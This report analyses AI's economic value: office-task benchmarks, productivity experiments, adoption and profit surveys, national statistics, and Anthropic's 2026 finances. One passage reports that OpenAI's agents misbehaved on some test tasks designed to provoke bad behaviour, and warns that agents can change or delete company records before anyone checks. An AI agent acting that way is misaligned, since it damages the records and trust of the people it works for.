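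A whole project can also fail in more ways. Suppose a client accepts an order of ten items only if all ten are good. A model that gets each item right 85% of the time, independently of the others, completes the order only about 20% of the time. The automation rate can therefore understate how useful a model is, because a project with nine good items out of ten counts as a failure. A freelancer who fixed the tenth item might still save several hours, but RLI doesn't measure that.

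In RLI, unlike in GDPval, the success rate stays flat or rises slightly as projects take humans longer. Many of the hours go into fiddly visual work. One freelancer reported spending 60 hours on a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds. Models still can't do some jobs that a skilled person finishes quickly, like transcribing music, but they can do some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

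Scores also depend heavily on how researchers choose tasks. APEX-Agents, a benchmark from Mercor, covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Its tasks take a person about two hours, compared with seven for GDPval, yet the best score in February 2026 was 30%. The model has to find the relevant documents among unrelated ones, and Mercor revised tasks to make them harder for models. A score of 30% therefore doesn't mean that models can do 30% of a banker's work. For the same reason, RLI's 15.8% isn't an estimate of the share of remote work that companies could automate.

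### Newer tests of longer office work

Several 2026 benchmarks try to test agents on office tasks as long as real projects. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) contains more than 1,000 tasks from 55 professional fields, developed with over 250 experts. The agent must operate a computer much as an employee would. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the agent carries information between programs and past records until it finishes a final product. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares the company's September 2026 model with GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July.

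| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0, with partial credit | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 41.4% |

In a simulation of the OSWorld tasks, GPT-6 Astra also needed only about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Partial credit makes the OSWorld scores overstate how useful the agents would be to a customer. An agent that fills in most of an expense claim correctly gets most of the points, but someone still has to find and finish the rest. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, lists a separate measure for OSWorld 2.0 that counts only completed tasks. Agents' Last Exam also has both a pass rate and a score that gives partial credit.

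Scores from different tables aren't always comparable. OpenAI reported a score of 40.5% for Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam in July and 48.7% for the same model in September. The difference is larger than GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, so changes in the test set-up may affect scores as much as a new generation of model does.

The tasks in *DAYJOB* (October 2026) are closer to everyday paperwork. The agent uses records in several formats to write credit memos, audit workpapers, patients' chart notes and appeal letters. Many of the tasks involve healthcare administration, such as insurance and pharmacy work. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) gives each office task a monetary value and publishes all its files and checking code, while GDPval and RLI keep most of their tasks private. A company can therefore test a model on OmegaUse-OfficeVal itself before buying, although public tasks may end up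 in the training data of future models.

### What happened when workers used AI

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the classic experiment in customer support, studied 5,172 agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages before ChatGPT was released. The assistant suggested replies during live chats, and the agents decided whether to use them. On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved the most in both speed and quality. The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

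The "good enough" formula may explain this. A newcomer may need ten minutes to work out an answer that a veteran already knows, while either can read a suggested reply in a few seconds. The suggestion saves the newcomer most of the ten minutes and the veteran almost nothing.

Experiments with programmers fit the same pattern. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers built a simple web server as fast as they could, and those using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished about 56% faster than those without it. The task was small, new to everyone and easy to check.

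Two years later, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested AI under much harder conditions. The researchers, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. They randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to allow or forbid AI use. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

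The developers didn't notice that AI had slowed them down. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, but they thought it had taken about 48. A company that asks its staff how much time AI saves them could therefore mistake a slowdown for a time saving.

METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025 but considers the results unreliable (METR, 2026). Many developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. They probably gain more from AI than those who took part, so the experiment is likely to underestimate the benefit. METR estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for developers returning from the first study and by 4% for new recruits, but both estimates were uncertain enough to be compatible with no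 effect.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that AI made work 6% faster overall. The speedup was 12% on tasks that developers had expected to go much faster with AI, and 25% for the developer who benefited most. Developers free to choose would use AI mainly on tasks where they expected it to help, so their gain per use is probably closer to 12% than 6%.

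AI's effect on ordinary office work is smaller than a benchmark like GDPval would suggest. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment covering about 7,000 workers at 66 companies, in which randomly chosen employees got an AI assistant inside the email, document and meeting software they already used. Those who used the assistant spent about two hours less on email each week, or 5% of a 40-hour week, but the researchers didn't detect any change in the amount or mix of work they did. Employees can answer email faster on their own, but they need others to agree before they can shorten a meeting or change a colleague's job.

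*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) found a larger effect on a narrower job. In an experiment, 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed ideas for new products, either alone or in pairs. People working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it. Halving the number of people would save much more than two hours a week, but coming up with ideas in a workshop is a small part of most jobs, and companies find out only years later whether an idea was any good.

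There is still little evidence on agents that do a whole piece of work. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) tested an agent that helps IT administrators manage the rules that control who can log in to a company's systems. Administrators with the agent worked faster and more accurately than those without it. The tasks had clear right answers, which makes the result easier to trust but harder to extend to work like writing a sales proposal.

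None of these experiments used the models of late 2026. The developers in METR's first study mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, now several generations old. Current models would probably produce larger gains in coding and drafting, where they have improved most. It is less clear whether they would change the result for email and meetings, because people with better drafts still need to coordinate with colleagues.

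### How often a model has to be right

Routine work repeats, so an average score isn't enough to judge whether a model can do it. A model that processes 90% of invoices correctly is easy to manage if it always fails on the same supplier's invoices, but if it fails at random, somebody has to check every invoice.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this difference for 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their 544 questions, grouped into 136 families of four close variants, are easy for people. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers ran each question six times and used the results to calculate how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

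| Model | Right on one try | Right four times out of four on the same question | Right 16 times out of 16 across a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna, a small model | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but got all 16 right in only 86% of families on average. Part of this drop occurs because each family gives a model 16 chances to fail. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, its 97.8% success rate would produce a perfect family only 70% of the time. The actual figure was 92.4%, because it nearly always failed on the same questions. A company could find most such failures by testing the model on past cases, and then leave those cases to people.

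Other models are less predictable. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Unpredictable errors are more dangerous for a business because a model can pass a trial on a task and then fail the same task a week later.

These numbers probably exaggerate how often models fail at ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several strong models had already got wrong, and they didn't let the models use a calculator, write code or search the web. People working without calculators or other aids answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set correctly on one try, which is worse than the leading models. A model that makes mistakes can still be good enough for clerical work if it makes fewer than a clerk would.

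But people and models fail on different questions. People were worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models often failed at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. This suggests that in an office, scanned forms, handwriting, charts and floor plans still need checking, even when the same model handles typed text well.

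The errors are easy to miss. About 40% of the failures that the researchers examined were near misses, such as a count that was off by one. The models also usually gave no warning. OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 7% of the failures, Google's in 14% and Anthropic's in 39%, so someone who checked only the answers marked as uncertain would miss most of the mistakes.

Whether a company can stop checking a model's work altogether depends on how much each error costs. Suppose an insurer has clerks who process claims for $5 each, and a model gets 2.2% of claims wrong, the same rate as GPT-6.2 Astra on one try. If each error costs $50 to fix, errors add $1.10 to the average claim, and the unchecked model is much cheaper than a clerk. If each error costs $500, they add $11, and the model costs more than it saves. The break-even point is about $227 per error, ignoring the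 price of the model and the clerks' own mistakes.

Agents that act inside a company's systems can make more damaging errors than chatbots that write drafts, because they can change or delete records before anyone checks. OpenAI tests its models on computer tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. Without the extra safeguard that OpenAI offers by default, GPT-6 Astra misbehaved in 2.4% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol in 22.0%. That is a large improvement in two months. A company would still want to know how often agents misbehave on its own systems, where errors affect real records, although the tasks are less hostile.

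### Routine work that remains untested

The evidence is strongest for work that starts with a clear request and ends in a file that a person checks, such as a report, quote, spreadsheet or piece of code. The support experiment also covers short conversations in which a person approves each reply, but much of an office worker's day fits neither description.

Part of the work that these benchmarks leave out is finding out what to do. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, private personal data, a company's own software or conversations with other people. When given shortened instructions, GPT-5 struggled in particular to work out the missing context. GPT-6 Astra may handle gaps better, since OpenAI says it asks questions when the answer could change the result, but the company gives only examples of this, with no comparison with human workers. RLI excludes projects that need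 direct contact with a client, including customer service and tutoring. Brand and Burnham note that all the tasks they reviewed give no information about a company's wider policies or strategy.

For this reason, Brand and Burnham expect that even models with perfect scores on these tests would change jobs more than replace them. People would spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it. That could still be worth a lot to customers, but the time spent checking would limit the savings.

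Few of these tests cover physical work. Artificial Analysis (2026) previewed a benchmark in November in which language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. A simulation provides little evidence about the cost of doing the same work with real machines, so the savings from current models have to come almost entirely from work people do on computers.

The largest gap in the evidence about computer work concerns tasks that companies repeat thousands of times, like matching invoices to orders or updating customer records. A model could save the most on these tasks, because nobody would need to read each result. But none of these studies measured how many errors reached customers when a model did such work unattended for months. A company would need to know that before it removed the person who checks the results.

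## Do the gains show up in company results and in the economy?

If AI saves as much on real work as it does in tests of single tasks, the savings should eventually appear in companies' accounts and in national statistics on output per hour. So far, most workers who use AI say it helps them, but only a minority of companies can see a benefit in their profits. Nobody can yet identify AI's effect in the national figures.

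### How many people use AI, and how many rely on it

About 25% of American workplaces now use AI, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The figure comes from a Census Bureau survey that asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI recently. In September 2023, only 3.7% said yes, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). Part of the increase came from a change in the survey's wording. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked about AI used to produce goods and services, and about 10% of businesses said yes. It then asked about AI used in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%. A shop that used ChatGPT only to write advertisements might have answered no before the change and yes after it. Of the earlier figures, only the 18% is directly comparable with today's 25%.

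Businesses have become better at predicting their own use of AI. In late 2023, they expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%, according to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper described by TechInformed. The latest share is 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses predicted six months earlier, and 28.2% expect to use AI within the next six months.

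The Census figure counts every firm equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that those firms employed 32% of workers. About 57% of the firms using AI had it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, strategy or IT.

Surveys of employees give higher numbers. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* indicator (2026) uses a panel of randomly recruited Americans. In August 2026, 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. Daily use was 44% in technology, 29% in finance, 24% in professional services, and 8% to 17% in every other industry.

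*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,275 workers about how much time AI saves them. A third said at least an hour a week, and 8% of workers accounted for half of all the hours saved. The respondents were online volunteers, so the sample is less representative than Gallup's, although the researchers weighted it to match the population.

Few companies let AI work unsupervised. Bain surveyed executives at 951 companies in 2026 and found that 7% ran fully autonomous agents in production. In 38%, a person had to approve the agent's actions, and in another 32%, a person stepped in when the agent couldn't handle something.

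| What the figure counts | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | Gallup |
| Workers who use AI for work at least once a month | 45% | Lazer and colleagues |
| Workers who say AI saves them at least an hour a week | 33% | Lazer and colleagues |
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a week | 32% | Gallup |
| Workplaces that use AI in any business function | 25% | Census Bureau, in Lichtenberg |
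| Employees who use AI at work every day | 16% | Gallup |
| Workers who say AI saves them eight or more hours a week | 9% | Lazer and colleagues |
| Large companies with fully autonomous agents in production | 7% | Bain |

The 53% includes both people who ask a chatbot to reword an email twice a year and people who direct coding agents all day. The lower rows matter more for judging the investment, because people who rely on AI use far more of it and are more likely to keep paying.

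### What companies report about costs and profits

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) is the consulting firm McKinsey's latest survey on AI, with 1,719 respondents in May and June 2026. Some 37% said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025, even though the share of organisations using AI at scale rose from 38% to 44%. Only 6% attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its value significant, also unchanged from 2025. Yet 80% said AI had made them personally more productive.

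Arithmetic explains part of this gap. Take a company with $100 million of sales, $30 million of wages and $10 million of operating profit. If a third of its employees use AI often and each saves 5% of their time, the time saved is worth $500,000, or 5% of profit. But profit rises by that much only if the company pays for fewer hours or sells more with the extra time. If it does this for a fifth of the saved hours, profit rises by 1%, before subtracting what it spends on AI. An executive could easily miss that among everything else that changes profit from year to year.

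Individual departments are more likely to notice a saving. In supply chain management, about 41% of respondents whose organisations used AI there reported lower costs, and most of those put the reduction at 10% or less. In marketing and sales, 37% reported higher revenue, usually by 5% or less. Nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had built some software with AI coding tools instead of buying it. This saves those organisations money, but partly at the expense of other software companies.

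Bain's survey compared companies' savings with what they had planned. The most common target was to cut costs by 11% to 20%, but among companies that measured the result, nearly 40% cut them by 10% or less. The Decoder's *Bain study finds companies miss AI savings targets* reports that 43% saved more than 10%, and 14% saved more than 21%. All the companies had more than $100 million in revenue, and Bain finished the survey in April (Carrier Management, 2026). A company can miss its target without losing money, and a large company that cuts a cost by 8% may be very pleased with its investment. The survey also covers older kinds of automation, such as software that copies data between programs, so the results are only partly about language models.

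Boston Consulting Group (BCG) reports a more favourable trend. In its 2025 study of 1,250 companies, *The Widening AI Value Gap*, 5% got substantial value from AI and 60% lagged behind. BCG's *AI Is Starting to Pay Off* (2026) found that almost half of companies were generating value. This is compatible with McKinsey's flat 37%, because a company can generate value in a few departments without a visible effect on its total profit. In a separate BCG survey of 152 chief executives, companies had benefited in targeted areas, but most struggled to extend the gains.

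The reported success rate of AI depends heavily on how success is defined. In a 2025 Bain survey of 197 companies, 59% were adopting generative AI in a meaningful way. The technology met or exceeded expectations in about 80% of cases. Of those satisfied companies, 62% also cited better business results, and 78% of these could point to a measurable change in revenue or costs. Multiplying the four shares gives about 23% of all the companies surveyed, so the same survey supports a headline of 80% or 23%.

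All these surveys ask people what they believe about their own organisation. When the questions stay the same, the answers are good evidence of how attitudes change, but they are poor evidence of how large the gains are. The lack of change in McKinsey's 37% is therefore more informative than the figure itself. The programmers in METR's 2025 experiment thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and an executive estimating AI's share of company profit has even less evidence to work from. About 70% of the McKinsey respondents who described using AI in their own work were executives or senior managers. The consulting firms also sell advice on AI, so they have a reason to report both large potential gains and widespread failure to achieve them.

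The BCG Henderson Institute, BCG's research arm, measured AI adoption at more than 600 listed American companies from the outside to avoid relying on self-reports. It classed only 6% as real adoption leaders, although 75% of S&P 500 companies had mentioned AI on earnings calls in the past year. The Census working paper found that firms using AI more broadly also performed better commercially. Neither result establishes that AI caused the success, since well-run and growing companies can more easily afford to experiment.

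### Jobs and payrolls

A large saving would be easiest to see in payroll. The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI had changed their total employment over the previous six months. In the survey that ended in February 2026, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease, nearly the same as two years earlier. These percentages give small firms as much weight as large ones. In the McKinsey survey, where large companies are better represented, 14% of respondents said AI had helped shrink their workforce over the past year, compared with the 32% who had expected it to a year earlier. Now 39% expect a reduction in the coming year.

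Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The count leaves out hiring freezes and vacancies that companies quietly leave unfilled. It may also include layoffs that companies made to pay for AI, which result from spending on the technology and are not evidence that it works. The monthly numbers are erratic, with employers attributing 38,579 announced cuts to AI in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October.

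The clearest sign of an effect is among young workers. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites an August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than the researchers would otherwise expect. Goldman also found weaker payroll growth in industries with more AI use, but a comparison between industries can't rule out other causes.

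Payroll savings from AI have so far been small next to the investment. In June, Goldman estimated that AI was reducing employment by about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries. That is 132,000 jobs over a year, which would save employers about $13 billion a year at $100,000 per job. Under the payback calculation, one year's data centres need to bring in about $320 billion of revenue a year. Companies can also gain from AI without cutting jobs, for example by growing without hiring, so payroll savings don't measure everything AI earns.

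### What national productivity figures can and can't show

Labour productivity is the inflation-adjusted value of what businesses produce per hour worked. If AI were transforming office work, productivity growth should eventually rise. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that labour productivity in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. The increase over the year to the third quarter of 2025 was 1.9% in the first estimate, published in the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), so growth barely changed while AI use spread.

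The survey by Lazer and colleagues gives a sense of how large an effect to look for. About 24% of workers said AI saved them between one and eight hours a week, and 9% said eight or more. The savings are therefore at least

0.24 × 1 + 0.09 × 8 = 0.96 hours per worker per week,

or about 2.4% of a 40-hour week. If these estimates were accurate and every hour became extra output, productivity would be about 2.5% higher than without AI. Spread over three years, that is roughly 0.8 percentage points a year. If only a third of the hours were real and became output, it would be under 0.3 points.

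An effect of 0.3 points would be hard to distinguish from the normal variation in the statistics. Output per hour grew at an annualised rate of 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.3% in the first quarter of 2026, which Quartz notes was first estimated at 0.8%. In early 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked in six consecutive quarters. Together with new data, this raised average productivity growth over the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2%. Such revisions can therefore be nearly as large as the effect economists are looking for.

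Productivity growth also began to accelerate too early for AI to be the main cause. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* dates the change to the beginning of 2023 and puts average growth since then at 2.7% a year. ChatGPT had only recently been released, and even in September 2023 fewer than 4% of businesses used AI. Something else must have started the acceleration and may still be contributing to it.

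The AI boom also complicates the figures. American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion a year above its 2022 level, or 2.1% of the economy. Building data centres changes national output and hours whether or not they are later used profitably. Interest rates, hiring, new companies and other technologies also affect the national average, and we can't observe the same economy without AI for comparison. Productivity growth, whether weak or strong, therefore doesn't prove whether AI is useful or paying for itself.

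### The capability overhang

Economists and companies give several explanations for why AI's gains on individual tasks are larger than its effect on company results, and these explanations have different consequences for investors. If customers aren't using today's models well, those models could earn much more without improving. But if the models themselves are the obstacle, higher revenue depends on better ones.

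OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines the overhang as the difference between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. To estimate its size, OpenAI counted the reasoning tokens (text a model generates while working through a problem before answering) that its models produced for each subscriber on the same $20 monthly plan. A user at the 95th percentile received seven times as many as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. OpenAI's employees averaged 15 times as many as the typical subscriber.

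Many customers also don't use all the tools available to them. Among monthly users of the business version of ChatGPT, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% the reasoning models and 12% search. In a survey of 9,000 workers at nearly 100 companies, those who used more of the advanced features reported saving more time. OpenAI gives the example of a Dutch family doctor who built custom versions of ChatGPT to draft replies to patients and estimates that they save her a third of her time.

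These comparisons show that people use ChatGPT very differently, but not that most people are missing out. A programmer may have difficult problems all day, while a receptionist has a few short letters to write. The receptionist would appear to have a large overhang even after using AI for everything it could usefully do. Reasoning tokens measure how much reasoning the model did, and a person can use thousands of them on a question of no value. OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT and wants people to use it more, acknowledges that the measure is an imperfect proxy for the models' real limits. It argues that the figures are conservative because they leave out its most expensive plan and software built on its models.

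Gallup's surveys have a similar problem. In Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, 45% of employees who used AI for one or two purposes said it made them more productive, compared with 90% of those who used it for seven or more. Kemp warns that people who already find AI valuable may look for more uses, and that some jobs offer more of them. Still, 77% of people who used AI for coding or automation reported a gain, while only 16% of AI users used it for coding and the same share for automation. Some of the others probably have work suited to these uses but haven't tried them.

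### Slow reorganisation and the J-curve

A model can save time on one step without making the whole process cheaper. If an insurer uses AI to draft its letters in a minute but each letter still waits three days for approval, customers get them only slightly sooner, and the insurer needs as many approvers as before. Most companies are still only saving time on individual steps. In Gallup's May 2026 survey, 65% of employees at organisations with AI said it had helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done.

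Executives in Bain's survey named access to their own data as the largest obstacle, ahead of budgets, skills and legal compliance. Bain also describes a success at Amazon, where tax staff used to spend 26 minutes on each change to value-added tax rules around the world. They now spend two minutes, using a generative AI system that monitors the changes, and experts accept 80% of its summaries without editing them. The work was narrow and repetitive, and Amazon already had the data in one place.

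The 6% of respondents that McKinsey classed as high performers are consistent with this explanation. Nearly three-quarters of them had fundamentally redesigned some of their work around AI, compared with a quarter of other respondents. But there were only 92 high performers, and McKinsey picked them because they reported good results. Companies that redesigned their work without seeing good results were counted in the other group. The comparison would be more convincing if McKinsey had first picked companies that redesigned their work and then followed their profits.

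Reorganisation can make productivity fall before it rises, which economists call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a company's employees spend 5% of their hours cleaning up data, rewriting procedures and learning new tools, while AI makes their remaining hours 2% more productive. Output per hour falls by about 3%, because 0.95 × 1.02 is about 0.97. A few years later, the preparation takes only 1% of hours and AI makes the rest 10% more productive, so output per hour is about 9% higher than at the start. The early work was an investment, but company accounts mostly record it as an ordinary cost, unlike spending on a building.

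The J-curve is hard to disprove, because a technology that will pay off later can look identical in its first years to one that never will, so the explanation needs a deadline. It becomes much weaker if the companies that adopted AI in 2023 don't pull ahead of those that started in 2026. The website The State of AI argues that the J-curve may justify patience, but it doesn't justify spending savings that haven't arrived. In Bain's survey, 44% of companies planned to fund new AI projects with savings from earlier automation.

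Some savings may also not appear until a recession. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs found that companies have historically postponed automation layoffs until downturns, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. A company can therefore keep paying clerks for years after it knows that it needs fewer of them.

The dip hurts AI sellers less than their customers, because a company in the middle of reorganising still pays for its subscriptions and tokens. The risk to sellers comes at renewal, if the company has not yet seen any benefit.

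### Time that workers keep

Employees may also keep the time they save for themselves. Someone who finishes a report in two hours instead of four can take a longer lunch or work less intensely, and hand it in when they would have anyway. Recorded hours and output stay the same, so neither the company's accounts nor the national statistics change. The employee is better off, but an employer has no reason to pay more for an AI tool that has this effect.

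The evidence is mixed on whether AI's gains show up in company results and in the economy. BCG's *AI at Work* (2026) found that 52% of 8,989 regular AI users said they saved at least eight hours a week, but more than half of the frontline office staff didn't move the saved time into strategic work. They may have rested or done more routine work instead. In a large office experiment by Dillon and colleagues, workers with an AI assistant spent less time on email, with no detectable change in the amount of work they did, as we would expect if workers don't turn the time they save into more output.

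Other surveys suggest that employers take up some of the time that AI saves. Lazer and colleagues found that 66% of workers in workplaces where almost everyone uses AI said their employer now expected more of them, compared with 25% where only a few people used it. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a finding by the monitoring company ActivTrak that AI users worked 90 minutes a day longer than other employees. People with heavy workloads may be the most likely to try AI, so this doesn't show that AI lengthened their day, but it does make it unlikely that most users are going home early.

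### The sceptical reading

Sceptics can explain the same results more simply by arguing that current models aren't good enough for most of the work companies pay for. The models help with drafting and searching, which fill only part of a job, and someone has to check everything else. On this view, the typical user in OpenAI's data ignores the advanced features because they don't help much at work.

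The limited autonomy of agents supports this reading, because companies save less when people have to check the work. In Bain's survey, 50% of companies that met their savings targets let agents act within guardrails or with more freedom, compared with 38% of those that missed their targets. But companies may insist on human approval because models make mistakes, because the law requires it, or because nobody has collected the evidence that would justify stopping. Bain itself considers human oversight of important decisions the right policy for now.

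The timing of the surveys weakens the sceptical case. Most cover experience up to spring 2026, often with cheaper or older models, and agents have improved considerably since then. A company that tried an agent in 2025 and gave up may not have tried again.

### What evidence would tell the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something different about what would raise companies' results.

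| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Capability overhang | Training people to use the same model better raises output |
| Slow reorganisation | Early adopters pull ahead of later ones, even with the same models |
| Workers keep the time | Tasks take less time, but output rises only when employers change targets or staffing |
| Models not good enough | Training and reorganisation help little, and results jump when a better model arrives |

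Existing data can't show which of these predictions is right. For example, Lazer and colleagues found that 83% of AI users with formal training saved at least an hour a week, compared with 67% of those without it. This suggests that training helps people get more out of existing AI, but employers may have trained the people whose work suited AI best.

An experiment with whole teams could separate the gains that come from the model from those that come from the organisation. A bank with 200 similar branches could give all of them the same model and randomly choose half for training and redesigned procedures. It could also give a newer model to a random half of each group. Comparing the four groups would show how much each change contributes and whether the bank needs both. The bank should measure the full cost of each completed loan application, including corrections, because employees' estimates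 of time saved are unreliable.

The experiment would have to run for more than a year to detect a J-curve, and AI labs would probably have replaced both models by then. The bank could keep some branches on the old model throughout. Results from those branches would be especially useful to investors because they would show how much more a company can get out of a model that has stopped improving.

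## Who pays for AI today, and does selling it make a profit?

Many companies can't see gains from AI in their accounts, yet they are paying far more for it than a year ago. Anthropic is the best-documented seller. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a company must file before selling shares to the American public, contains the company's accounts and main risks. It came out on October 26, and an amended version a week later added third-quarter results.

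### Anthropic's revenue and profit in 2026

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times the $1.16 billion of a year earlier (a 1,300% increase), according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Revenue in the third quarter alone was $17.0 billion.

The table combines figures from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) with margins from *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The first-quarter amounts are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter amounts.

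| Anthropic in 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating income | −$1.7 billion | $1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 15% |

Operating income is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest, tax and changes in the value of financial contracts. Anthropic's adjusted version also leaves out pay in shares and non-cash gifts to charity. On that basis the company made $1.62 billion in the first half, or 10% of revenue. Without those exclusions, it had an operating loss of $693 million. The $2.3 billion difference used no cash, but it is a real cost to shareholders, who own a smaller part of the company each time it pays staff in shares.

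Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion of cash in the same six months. Its capital spending was only $482 million because its cloud providers have bought most of the chips it uses. The table therefore doesn't show the profits of most of the companies that pay for the data centres.

### The $80 billion loss

Anthropic's net loss for the first half was $80.7 billion, one of the largest half-year losses any company has ever recorded. About $72.4 billion of it came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares on terms agreed in advance. For example, if an investor lends a company $100 million that can be converted into shares worth $100 million at the time, and the company's value then triples, the note is a claim on $300 million of shares. The company reports the extra $200 million as a loss, although it has paid out no cash.

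This kind of loss grows when investors become more optimistic about the company. It reflects a real cost to the older shareholders, who will give up $300 million of shares for $100 million of cash, but it isn't evidence about whether selling AI is profitable. The third quarter's net loss of $23.3 billion included another $21.9 billion charge, mostly of the same kind. Mowshowitz considers the notes effectively converted already, and the company will no longer have to revalue them once they become shares.

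### Where the cost of training goes

Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion in the first half of the year on computing to serve its customers, or 15 cents for each dollar of revenue. If that were its only cost, selling AI would be very profitable. But a lab also needs computing to train new models and run experiments. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent about $5.6 billion on computing for all purposes, and its revenue was 2.08 times that amount. In late 2025, it was still spending more on computing than it took in.

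Press accounts differ on the total cost of computing in the first half. Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research and development on top of the $2.4 billion for serving customers, which would make $12.1 billion. Tully's figures suggest that the $9.7 billion already covers everything. He reports that revenue overtook the cost of computing in the first quarter, when revenue was $4.7 billion, so computing must have cost less than that in the quarter and less than $10.3 billion over the half year. If $9.7 billion is the total, serving customers took about a quarter of it, and training, research and other uses took the rest.

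Accountants generally treat research as a cost in the year a company pays for it, but spread the price of a data centre over its useful life. A lab can therefore report losses even if every model it makes earns back its costs. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion on training a model this year. Next year the model brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, leaving $3 billion, three times what it cost to train. But the lab spends $5 billion on a successor the same year, so it reports a loss of $2 billion.

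Whether to count the cost of training a successor model depends on what customers would do if the lab stopped training. If they would leave within months for a better model elsewhere, training is a running cost, like replacing worn-out machines. If most would stay, it is an investment in growth that the lab could cut whenever it wanted to show a profit. Anthropic's adjusted operating income counts training as a cost, though it excludes share-based pay and charity. The company's 19% margin in the second quarter is therefore what remained after it had paid for work on its next models, so it is much better evidence of a profitable business than the 15 cents.

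### The slower third quarter

Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Growth rates usually fall as a company gets larger, but the number of dollars added fell too, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic, First Read* that this was the first time that number had fallen from one quarter to the next.

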